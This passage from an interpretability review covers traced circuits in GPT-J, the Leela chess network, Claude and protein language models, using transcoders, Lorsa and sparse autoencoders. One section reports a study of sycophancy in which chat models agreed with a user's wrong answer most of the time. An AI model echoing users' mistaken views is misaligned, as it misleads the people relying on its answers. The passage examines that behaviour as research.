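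Halawi and colleagues also traced the loss to specific components. In GPT-J, zeroing only the late attention heads helped about as much as zeroing the late layers entirely, while zeroing only the late feed-forward steps did almost nothing. They then used a toy task to find five heads that attend to the false labels of similar examples. Removing them closed 38.9% of the gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with incorrect labels, averaged over the 14 tasks, while removing random heads barely helped. This mechanism is more specific than any proposed for Leela's preference for safety. It is also simpler, because the wrong answer is in the prompt and the heads only have to copy it.

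It is less clear, however, that GPT-J makes a mistake. Text that has used the wrong labels 40 times in a row will most likely go on using them, so a model trained to predict text should probably do the same. GPT-J's late layers would then move it closer to what its training rewards, the opposite of what happens in Leela. In Leela's mate in two, nobody can argue that the queen's retreat is a reasonable reading of the task.

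A second case is sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion about the answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Sandmann and colleagues cite this as an override like Leela's, and the paper's title suggests the same.

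The logit-lens results don't really support that description. Llama 3.1 8B develops a preference for the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt contains no opinion. When the prompt does contain one, the model doesn't develop a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer, so there is little to override. Wang and colleagues also reduced the agreement by copying in activations from a prompt without the opinion, but they did this at layer 32, Llama's last layer, so the swap comes close to replacing the answer itself.

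Late feed-forward steps seem to cause much of Leela's rejection of correct moves, and they may play a similar part in language models. A study by McGrath and colleagues, described in *LLM Factoscope* (2023), found that these steps often lower the probability of a language model's most likely token. However, this is a weaker effect than replacing a correct answer.

Figures in *Darkness Visible* (2026) give a rough estimate of how often a language model loses a correct prediction in ordinary text. Under the tuned lens, a 12-layer model ranks the correct next token first at some layer for 47% of about 205,000 tokens, but its final output is correct for only 39%. The model therefore had the correct prediction and lost it for at least 8% of the tokens, compared with about 4.5% of general puzzles for Leela. But several words can often continue a sentence equally well, so an early layer may match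 the text by chance, and many of these losses may not be errors of the kind Leela makes when it misses a mate.

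## Splitting Leela's whole computation into sparse features

Sandmann and colleagues traced many of Leela's rejected moves to a late feed-forward step, but couldn't say what that step computes. Lin and colleagues tried to describe every step of a Leela network. They trained a sparse substitute for each attention step and each feed-forward step, then traced which features make the network favour a particular move.

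Their network, BT4, is bigger than the one Jenner and colleagues studied, with 480 attention heads instead of 360. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles, and it won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

### Substitutes for attention and feed-forward steps

Lin and colleagues used transcoders for the feed-forward steps. Each transcoder has 16,384 features, 16 times the number of activations on a square, and a TopK rule keeps only the 30 most active features on each square.

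A transcoder processes one square at a time, so it can't replace attention. Attention also has its own form of superposition, in which a head may perform several unrelated functions or share a single function with other heads.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed a substitute called Lorsa, originally for language models. It replaces a layer's few heads with thousands of simpler ones, each of which moves only a single number between squares instead of a list. The activation of head $h$ on square $i$ is

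$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h \,\big(w_V^h \cdot x_j\big),$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations on square $j$, $w_V^h$ is the direction the head reads, and $A_{ij}^h$ is the weight from square $j$ to square $i$. The head then adds a fixed direction to square $i$, scaled by $z_i^h$.

The activation is a sum over squares, so a researcher can see how much each square contributed. Suppose a bishop on d3 gives a head a value of 5, every other square gives it 0, and the head's weight from d3 to h7 is 0.8. The head's activation on h7 is then 0.8 × 5 = 4, all of it from the bishop.

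Lin and colleagues gave each layer 16,384 of these heads, again with 30 active per square, and treated each head as a feature. They trained both kinds of substitute on 12.5 million positions (800 million squares) from human games on Lichess.

### From features to a graph of causes

A single position activates up to 57,600 features, with up to 60 on each of the 64 squares in each of 15 layers. To find the ones that matter for a move, Lin and colleagues remove one feature at a time from the real network, let the remaining layers run, and record how the move's probability changes. In their main example, they keep the 200 features with the largest effects.

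They then connect these features. For each pair, they remove the earlier feature $f_i$ and measure the relative change in the later one,

$$\text{Eff}(f_i, f_j) = \frac{a_j' - a_j}{a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the later feature's activation before the removal and $a_j'$ its activation afterwards. They draw an arrow if the change is more than about a tenth. The resulting graph, which they call a reasoning pathway, runs from simple facts about the board to the move.

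The graph depends little on the steering strength. Across 100 positions, a move's probability changed almost in proportion to that strength, with an average correlation of 0.96. An arrow may represent a direct influence or one that passes through features missing from the graph, because the rest of the network runs normally after each removal.

### What the features represent

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and ordinary neurons from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. For consistency, meaning how much the cases that activate a feature have in common, transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The players didn't see which squares each Lorsa feature drew on, which probably lowered the Lorsa score. Complexity scores averaged only 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for Lorsa features, so many of the consistent features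 may represent fairly simple things. Lin and colleagues don't report how many features the players rated.

They also wrote rules for 21 features and compared each rule with the squares where the feature is active.

| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
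| A square an enemy rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square next to the enemy king where a queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| A rook or queen that a check will win | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The features with perfect scores repeat information already in the input. Descriptions of tactics are correct less often when the feature is active, and most of these features are inactive in the majority of positions that fit their description.

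Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which a dictionary has several narrow features for what a person would call one concept. For example, the mate-threat feature might cover only one kind of mate threat. This explanation is plausible, but to confirm it they would have to specify which kind and write a rule that captures it.

The 21 features were also selected from almost half a million because they were interpretable. The table therefore can't show what share of all features anyone can describe, which is what the naming test measures. Describing them all would require automation, and Lin and colleagues found that language models still struggled to interpret the features even when given the board and the active squares.

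### A missed mate in one

In the paper's main example, White can mate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and no black piece can recapture. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves nearly every mate-in-one puzzle.

The mate depends on the bishop, and three Lorsa features in different layers carry information from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut this connection in all three, the mate's probability fell only to 23.4%. When they steered the features with $\alpha = -2$, it fell to 0.7%. They attribute the difference to redundancy. The three features write in similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features), so steering strongly along those directions can also cancel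 other copies of the same information.

However, setting $\alpha = -2$ removes a feature and also adds the same amount in the opposite direction. The drop to 0.7% is good evidence that the direction matters for this move, but it is a poor measure of how much of BT4's information about the bishop comes from these three features.

A test involving Black's rook on f7 is more convincing. The rook covers the knight on g7, but the knight blocks it from reaching h7. A Lorsa feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook covers, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied the activation from g7 to h7, which should make the later layers compute as if the rook protected the pawn. This had the effects one would expect from the feature's name. The mate's probability fell to 9.3%, a later feature that marks h7 as a target for the queen dropped to zero, and one that marks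 it as a square for a queen check or mate fell by 31.5%.

Lin and colleagues also tried to explain why BT4 misses the mate. Removing White's pawn from g2 raises the mate's probability to 91.7%, and ablating the own-pawn feature on that square raises it to 90.6%. They argue that because the pawn protects the queen on h3 and shields White's king, BT4 overvalues defence and gives less priority to a quick win.

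The evidence for this explanation is weak. Ablating the pawn feature lowers a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%, and that feature tends to be more active when the queen is protected. But steering the queen-exchange feature down directly raises the mate's probability by only 3.6 points, out of a total rise of 62. It also raises the probability of the queen capture on d7 by 2 points, whereas ablating the pawn feature cuts that probability from 26.1% to 0.3%. So the queen-exchange feature can't be the main way the pawn affects the choice.

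In a second test, copying a feature for rook and queen threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%. Ablating the pawn feature lowered it to 1.2%, so the pawn clearly matters, but most of the reason is still unknown.

### Other positions

Another graph covers the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues used as their running example. Features for a rook attack are active on h4, where the rook will give mate, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer helps carry this information to g6. Other features represent the black pawn's defence of g6. Jenner and colleagues knew that information about h4 reached g6, and the graph suggests what some of that information is. Lin and colleagues didn't test this with interventions like those on the missed mate.

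Lin and colleagues also compared the graphs for BT4's two leading moves across many positions. Of the 100 most influential features for each move, the two moves share about 13, compared with less than one for random sets. They conclude that BT4 works on candidate moves in parallel and mostly separately. That would fit Cruz's results, which did not show whether Leela compares its lines of play or just scores each one.

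When BT4 strongly prefers one move, the overlap falls to about three features. Part of that drop could be noise, because the second move in these positions has a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues mainly study moves above 25% because effects on less likely moves are noisier.

### How much of the computation the substitutes reproduce

Every substitute has an explained variance above 0.6, calculated with the same formula as the $r^2$ of the AlphaZero probes. The error averages less than 30% of the size of the output. Unfortunately, the attention substitutes do worst in the middle layers, where the look-ahead experiments found much of their evidence.

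These figures come from testing each substitute separately, and errors could build up if all 30 ran in sequence. Lin and colleagues don't report how well BT4 plays with all of its steps replaced, so there is no result for the completeness test. They made their causal measurements by changing the real network, which avoids the build-up of errors. But a graph can include only features in the dictionary, which may miss up to 40% of the variation in a step's output.

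### Features in a human-like chess model

*Chessformer* provides a less selective sample of features, taken from Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 8,192 features on two of the network's eight layers. Its features can contribute to the output of later layers as well as their own.

They annotated the first 20 features from each layer, an almost unbiased sample because the order is arbitrary. Of the 38 features with published captions, they marked six as not interpretable and a seventh as not fully interpretable. The others include features for a square where a knight can give check, an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank, and an enemy knight pinned by a bishop.

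More than 80% of the sampled features therefore have a description, which is the closest any of these chess studies comes to passing the naming test. The share for the whole network is probably lower, because the researchers chose layers that had looked most interpretable in preliminary work. They also wrote the captions from each feature's strongest activations and, unlike Lin and colleagues, didn't check them against rules. A few captions join unrelated patterns, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option".

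The transcoder's reconstruction error is only 1.6%, but it had an easier task than Leela's. Its reported sparsity of 0.90 presumably means a tenth of its features are active at once, which would be hundreds per square, compared with 30 for Leela's.

Nobody has yet used these features to trace how Maia-3 chooses a move. Litman found a good candidate for such a trace, a knight fork of king and queen, by ablating the model's attention heads at different rating settings. The heads that matter for the fork were on average 0.86 layers deeper at a rating of 2500 than at 700. The shift was 0.40 layers for a knight move that only gives check and 0.34 for one that only attacks the queen. The fork's shift is larger than the other two combined, so Maia-3 may process the fork as a pattern in its own right. Litman suggests using transcoders to test this.

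### Circuit tracing in language models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version of this method for language models in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues used the Haiku transcoder for the study that includes the rhyming rabbit.

To trace a prompt, the researchers replace the feed-forward steps with the transcoder and add back whatever it gets wrong on that prompt. They also hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values the model computed. With these fixed, each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the transcoder's errors. The contribution from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

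$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Each arrow is therefore a direct influence, calculated in the substitute, whereas an arrow in a Leela graph is a total influence measured in the real network.

In one example, Claude has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This result is stronger evidence than the rook test in Leela, because the intervention produced a specific new answer instead of only weakening the old one.

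Feature names can be unreliable, even for simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. Ameisen and colleagues checked its arithmetic features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had mislabelled many of them from text examples alone. For instance, they had thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't test most language model features on every possible case, so similar mistakes would be harder to catch. For Leela, Lin and colleagues can use the rules of chess as a comparable check.

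### How faithful the traced graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues ran the small model with all its feed-forward steps replaced and its attention working normally. To exclude trivial cases, they tested it on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token half the time. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Claude, with 235 active.

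Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of unexplained errors. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, was 0.80 for the small model. The stricter replacement score, which counts only influence traced back to the prompt, was 0.61. The replacement score was only 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer, the design Lin and colleagues used for Leela.

Those scores are for full graphs, which are too large to read. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that they found the pruned graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts. Lin and colleagues show graphs for five chess positions but give no success rate.

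The arrows partly predict what happens in the real model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the substitute responds much as the model does, but the differences grow over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed in their interventions too, so these tests couldn't reveal effects that work by redirecting attention.

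This is a serious omission. In one prompt, Claude has to complete "Aunt" after seeing the name "Aunt Sally" earlier. The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why attention went to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the answer B to the letter B in the prompt and skips the step where Claude identifies 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

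They also ran into feature splitting, as Lin and colleagues did. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. The features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

### Later work on language models

Most later studies using the method still hold attention fixed, including Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to images and relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) applied the method to models with as few as 68.5 million parameters, smaller than the Leela networks. They found features shared between languages in the middle layers, and changed the language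 of the output by altering a few features in the last layers.

The substitutes have improved. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and lists frozen attention as the first limitation to address.

One way to avoid this problem is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes retraining GPT-2 to use far fewer attention connections. In the retrained model, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads account for 90% of the influence between features. The graphs are simpler, but they describe a different network from the original.

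The other way is to use Lorsa, as in Leela. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoders with Lorsa. A team at Fudan University, where Lorsa originated, produced the graphs. The graphs also show which pairs of features make a Lorsa feature attend from one token to another. The Leela graphs don't separate what makes a feature attend from the information it carries.

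### Leela and language models on the same measures

| Measure | Leela (BT4) | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | About 490,000 | 10 million (18-layer model), 30 million (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Active features per square or token, all layers | 900 | 88 (18-layer model), 235 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Explained variance | Above 0.6 for every substitute | About 0.7 to 0.8 (GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B) |
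| Same top choice with substitutes running | Not reported | 50% (18-layer model) |
| Attention | Replaced with features | Usually held fixed |

Leela's dictionary is far smaller, as expected for a network that only plays chess. But Leela has more features active at once, so a reader doesn't start with a simpler graph. The number is higher partly because it includes attention and partly because Leela's separate transcoders repeat a feature in every layer where a cross-layer transcoder can use just one.

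The two figures for explained variance aren't quite equivalent, because Leela's 0.6 is a minimum and its lowest values come from attention, which the language-model figure excludes. The feed-forward substitutes might well be about as accurate in Leela as in the language model.

Features were also easier to interpret than neurons in both Leela and language models. Chess players judged this for Leela, while Ameisen and colleagues used language models as judges. The scores aren't comparable, and neither result suggests that chess features are clearer than language features. Leela's advantage is that researchers can check a feature's name against the rules of chess. These checks often show that the name is too broad.

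Qwen3-1.7B would be the fairest comparison, because its substitutes are the same two kinds as Leela's. Neuronpedia's release includes no fidelity figures for them. Researchers could run both networks with every step replaced and count how often each network's top choice stays the same, though chance agreement would be higher for Leela because chess has fewer options.

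## What sparse autoencoders find in protein language models

Lin and colleagues had to write a rule for each Leela feature they wanted to check, and they wrote 21. For proteins, biologists have already done most of this work. Curators of the Swiss-Prot database record which amino acids in a protein bind a metal, which form a helix, and which belong to a region with a known function. A program can compare these records with every feature in a dictionary, so researchers can measure how much of the dictionary matches something biologists had already named.

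Earlier work on attention gave researchers reason to expect matches with known biology. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which up to 63% of a protein language model's strongest attention links joined amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. But a link between two positions doesn't show what the network represents about either of them, which researchers hope to learn from a dictionary of features.

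### From a protein to a dictionary

For InterPLM, Simon and Zou used the smallest ESM-2 network, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. They ran the network on five million proteins from a database used in its training, then trained autoencoders on the activations. Each autoencoder has 10,240 features, so it turns a protein of 200 amino acids into a table of 200 rows and 10,240 columns, mostly filled with zeros.

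For each layer, the researchers trained 20 autoencoders with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot labels. This favours concepts that biologists already know, since another autoencoder might reconstruct the activations equally well with features that match fewer labels. However, they calculated the final scores on proteins they hadn't used to choose the autoencoders.

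The autoencoders reconstruct the network's activations well. Simon and Zou replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the network became at predicting hidden amino acids. On a scale where setting the layer to zero scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%, the six autoencoders scored between 98.4% and 100%. The scale is lenient because a network with a whole layer set to zero predicts very badly, so a small loss on this scale may still matter for some proteins.

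### Matching features with labels

To compare features with labels, Simon and Zou scaled each feature so that its highest activation across 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins was 1. For each pair of feature and label, they tried five cut-offs above which the feature counts as on and kept the best. They used half of the proteins to find promising pairs among the 433 labels and the other half to test them. A pair counted as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 on both halves.

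Their F1 score counts precision by amino acid but recall by region. Counting by region raises recall from 0.011 to 1 for the feature that marks only two positions in a long region of tyrosine recombinases, a group of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The higher figure better reflects how useful the feature is for finding these enzymes, since it is active in all 45 of those in the test set and nowhere else.

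The same rule also makes it easier for less precise features to match. A feature that is active on a random 1% of amino acids has a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of touching a given region of 300 amino acids. Even a random feature can therefore reach high recall on long regions. If recall is 1, a precision of $P$ gives an F1 score of $2P/(1+P)$, which exceeds 0.5 when $P$ exceeds one third. This means a feature can have nearly two thirds of its activity outside the label and still count as a match.

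Whether a precision of one third is impressive depends on how common the label is. If a label covers one amino acid in 2,000, a random feature has a precision of 0.0005, so one third is impressive. If it covers one in five, a random feature has a precision of 0.2, and one third is less than twice that. A match is good evidence that a feature is related to a rare label, but much weaker evidence that the label accurately describes the feature.

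Lin and colleagues counted recall for Leela square by square, which is the stricter method. Their feature for a threatened mate had a recall of 10%, which might have been much higher if marking any one of the several squares involved in the threat had counted. The recall figures for chess and protein features therefore can't be compared directly.

### Features compared with neurons

In the best layer, Simon and Zou matched 2,548 sparse autoencoder features and 46 neurons to Swiss-Prot labels. The features covered 143 different labels and the neurons covered 15. Simon and Zou take the difference as strong evidence of superposition.

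Comparing 2,548 features with 46 neurons exaggerates the difference, because the dictionary has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The 46 neurons are 14% of the layer's 320, and 2,548 features would be 25% of the dictionary. Even that may be too high, since Simon and Zou also report that fewer than 20% of features match Swiss-Prot labels. They probably counted pairs of features and labels, so that a feature matching two labels counts twice. Bulloni and colleagues' later review gives 2,309 features instead of 2,548, with the same 46 neurons and 143 labels.

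The number of labels matched is the better comparison. A larger dictionary is more likely to match each label by chance, but a dictionary of the same size trained on a network with shuffled weights matched none. The sparse features therefore seem to separate biological concepts that the neurons mix together.

On average, about 18 features match each of the 143 labels, and some features that match the same label differ in ways a biologist would recognise. For example, three features are active at the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One marks a helix and a strand just before the loop where the reaction takes place, and the other two mark different spots near the loop.

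Other features match a label that is too narrow for them. Three features match the label for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which import nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One has an F1 score of 0.998 and is active on almost nothing else. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they are also active on other barrel-shaped proteins. "Beta barrel" would describe these two better, but both easily pass the cut-off for the narrower label.

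Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, asked whether a feature for a binding site would change on a related protein that has lost the function. Related proteins usually have similar sequences and functions, so a feature that depends only on family resemblance could match a binding-site label very well unless the test includes proteins that keep the resemblance but lack the function.

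### Features without a label

Many features match no Swiss-Prot label. Some of them may represent nothing a person could describe, while others may represent something the curators don't record. To find out, Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe a random sample of 1,200 features.

For each feature, Claude received a table of proteins on which the feature's highest activation ranged from zero to the maximum. The table listed each protein's name, family and function, and the amino acids where the feature was most active. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest activation on other proteins. The median correlation between the predictions and the real values was 0.72.

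The best descriptions are specific. One feature marks the metal-binding positions in the Nudix box, a short motif in a group of enzymes, and its description gave a correlation of 0.98. Claude's predictions were less accurate for a feature that marks an unusual spiral of strands called a hexapeptide beta helix. That feature has no Swiss-Prot label and occurs in proteins with many different functions. Across the sample, the accuracy of a description was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot label (correlation 0.11), so features without a good label are not much harder to describe than the others.

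However, Claude had to predict only how strongly a feature would activate somewhere in the protein, not where. The test also deliberately included many proteins that activated the feature strongly and several that did not activate it at all. A description that named the right protein family could therefore do well even if it was wrong about what the feature marks within the protein.

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tested the position in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*. They trained their own dictionaries of 10,240 features on the same small ESM-2 network and tried to predict which amino acids each feature is active on. They made one set of predictions from the labels in InterPro, a collection of protein databases, and another from 44 measurements of the protein's local shape and composition, such as how sharply the chain bends within ten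 amino acids on either side.

They called a feature annotated if the predictions were significantly better than when the feature's active positions were shuffled within each protein. They also measured the accuracy of the shape-based predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.01 for random guesses, because a typical feature is active on roughly 1% of a protein.

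| Layer | Annotated by a database label | Annotated by local shape | Shape-annotated features with an area above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 84% | 5% |
| 4 | 61% | 93% | 18% |
| 6 | 68% | 94% | 8% |

Local shape is related to nearly every feature, but it rarely predicts a feature's activity well. Even in layer 4, only 6% of the shape-annotated features have an area above 0.6. Researchers can therefore name less than a fifth of this network's features if a name has to fit closely, but more than nine tenths if it only has to fit better than chance. AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes, so Setlur and colleagues partly explained one network with the output of another, although they repeated the analysis on a few experimentally determined structures.

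The measurements were more useful for separating features that share a database label. Four features in layer 4 match a region found in histidine kinases and the protein HSP90. On one example protein, one feature marks the two ends of a group of helices, another marks the middle of that group, a third marks the stretches that connect it to the next group, and the fourth marks the next group itself. Local shape could distinguish 78% of the features in this layer that shared a label. These labels are correct but too broad, which is the opposite of the problem with the barrel features.

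### General features and protein families

Swiss-Prot labels don't show whether a feature represents something general, such as a helix, or a detail found in only one group of related proteins. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this in a larger ESM-2 network with 650 million parameters. They called a feature family-specific if its activity predicted, with an F1 score above 0.7, whether a protein belongs to a particular family.

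Sparse autoencoders found both general features, which are active across many protein families, and features specific to one family. One general feature is active on disordered regions, stretches with no fixed shape. A family-specific feature is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that let bacteria resist penicillin, and barely active on similar helices in other proteins. The general features were narrower than expected. There were separate features for the start of a helix, for helices buried inside the protein and for helices of a certain length, rather than one for all helices.

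Family-specific features are most common in the early and middle layers. The mix of general and family-specific features also depends partly on the autoencoder's settings. Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when they allowed fewer features to be active at once, and still more when they enlarged the dictionary.

The family-specific features fit an existing account of how these networks make predictions. According to Adams and colleagues, earlier work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that protein language models store common motifs and the contacts within them, and do not learn the physics of folding. A network that can identify a beta-lactamase can predict a hidden amino acid from what usually appears at that position in beta-lactamases. However, finding these features doesn't show how much the network relies on them.

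Adams and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the features to predict properties of proteins, then looked at which features had the largest weights. A large weight is a clue to what an unlabelled feature might represent. For proteins that belong in the cell nucleus, the probe relied on features for the short signals that direct them there. One of these signals has two parts separated by a linker of varying length, and the feature for it is active on both parts whatever the linker's length.

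Some probes use cruder information. In an early layer, the most important feature for predicting helices is active on proline, an amino acid that often appears where helices end. Most of the middle-layer features that help predict whether a protein withstands heat represent single amino acids, so a probe on those layers does little more than measure the protein's composition. A researcher who fitted the probe to the raw activations would have seen only its accuracy and might have overestimated what the network had learned about stability.

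Other features remain unexplained. One that helps predict whether a protein sits in a membrane activates mainly on long runs of alanine, and Adams and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the cause could be a bias in the training data, a fault in the autoencoder or the network, or a biological mechanism that nobody has discovered. The feature's activations alone can't show which explanation is right.

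In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) looked for features of whole proteins. They compared these with terms from Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where in the cell they do it, and used Claude to label the features. The method might expand 480 neurons to 20,000 features, according to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. The features mostly represent protein families and certain functions.

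This result agrees with Adams and colleagues' finding, but the study's design makes such a result likely. A family is a property of a whole protein, while a metal-binding site may involve only a few amino acids. A single list of activations for the entire protein will therefore tend to preserve information about the family and obscure information about the site.

### Larger networks

The reviewers on PREreview had also asked why Simon and Zou studied only the smallest ESM-2. The revised version of InterPLM, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, adds the ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. Simon and Zou found substantially more known concepts in that network.

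Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison with a still larger network. They trained dictionaries of 20,480 features, with about 100 active per amino acid, on ESM-2 networks with 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and scored the features against 476 Swiss-Prot labels by Simon and Zou's method. The ranges in the table cover both a standard TopK autoencoder and a Matryoshka autoencoder, in which small groups of features must each reconstruct the activations on their own so that the most general features come first.

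| Type of label | Number of labels | Matched at 8 million parameters | Matched at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 20–28% | 75–76% |
| Regions of interest | 55 | 18–24% | 35–36% |
| Short motifs | 37 | 5–8% | 14–16% |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 13% | 33% |
| All labels | 476 | 15.1–20.0% | 48.9% |

The larger network did better on every type of label in the table, and the type of autoencoder made little difference. The scoring may partly explain why domains did much better than short motifs, because a feature can easily overlap part of a long domain but has to be in exactly the right place to overlap a short motif.

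Results from different studies are harder to compare. Simon and Zou matched 143 of 433 labels, or 33%, in the same 8-million-parameter network for which Parsan and colleagues report 20% at best. The two studies used different lists of labels and different autoencoders, and Simon and Zou had selected theirs by how well they matched labels. A gap of 13 percentage points for the same network is a good reason to distrust small differences between studies, but it is much smaller than the effect of network size that Parsan and colleagues found using the same method throughout.

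The 3-billion-parameter network does better on the concept test, but this doesn't show that larger protein language models are easier to interpret. The network is also better at predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein, so it probably contains more biological information for an autoencoder to find. The concept test starts from the labels. In the naming test, which starts from the features, Parsan and colleagues found at most 2,677 matching pairs among 20,480 features. Even if each pair involves a different feature, about 87% of the features have no matching label.

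### Describing a whole dictionary

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a group of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 described each of the 16,384 features in a dictionary for layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter ESMC network and sorted the features into 14 categories.

| Category | Features |
|---|---|
| Structural motifs | 3,096 |
| Sites that bind other molecules | 2,984 |
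| Domains | 2,254 |
| Association with membranes | 1,938 |
| Disordered regions | 1,431 |
| Catalytic function | 1,189 |
| Interaction sites | 1,003 |
| Unusual amino-acid composition | 967 |
| Chemical modifications after synthesis | 698 |
| Repeats | 284 |
| Sequence motifs | 269 |
| Three other categories together | 271 |

This is the most complete result on the naming test for any network discussed so far, but some of the descriptions may be wrong. If one of the three smallest categories is for features the agents couldn't describe, it holds at most 271 features, or 1.7%. By comparison, the researchers who captioned 38 features of the chess network Maia-3 marked six as not interpretable. Protein features may be clearer than chess features, but a language model asked to describe something will usually produce a description. The category counts don't measure the descriptions' accuracy,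 unlike the correlation of 0.72 for Claude's descriptions of ESM-2 features.

Researchers also choose the number of features. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* offers dictionaries of between 8,192 and 131,072 features for the same layer. A small dictionary may have a single feature for all metal-binding sites, while a large one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same splitting in Claude. Neither network contains a fixed number of concepts, so "all 16,384 features" means all the features of one particular autoencoder.

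### Features shared by two networks

Although features depend heavily on the autoencoder, different networks can produce similar ones. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares ESM-2 (650 million parameters) with ESM-3 (1.4 billion). ESM-3 can also take in structure tokens, which encode a protein's three-dimensional shape. The study found counterparts in both networks for 78% of the features, compared with 14.2% in a control based on random permutations.

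The shared features also contain most of the information about function. They predicted functional sites with an AUROC of 0.925 (0.5 is chance), while features found in only one network reached 0.661. Part of that gap may exist because shared features outnumber the rest by more than three to one.

ESM-2 seems to have learned from sequences alone many of the features that ESM-3 uses to process shapes. The ESM-3 features that respond most to structure tokens, an input ESM-2 lacks, make up 15.2% of the total. They resemble ESM-2's features more closely than the features that structure tokens don't affect do (a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.45). They are also associated with more Gene Ontology terms (134 compared with 29). Information about shape enters ESM-3 mainly through a single attention head in the first layer. Ablating this head changed the predicted local structure at 40% of amino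 acids, while ablating random heads in the same layer changed it at fewer than 17%.

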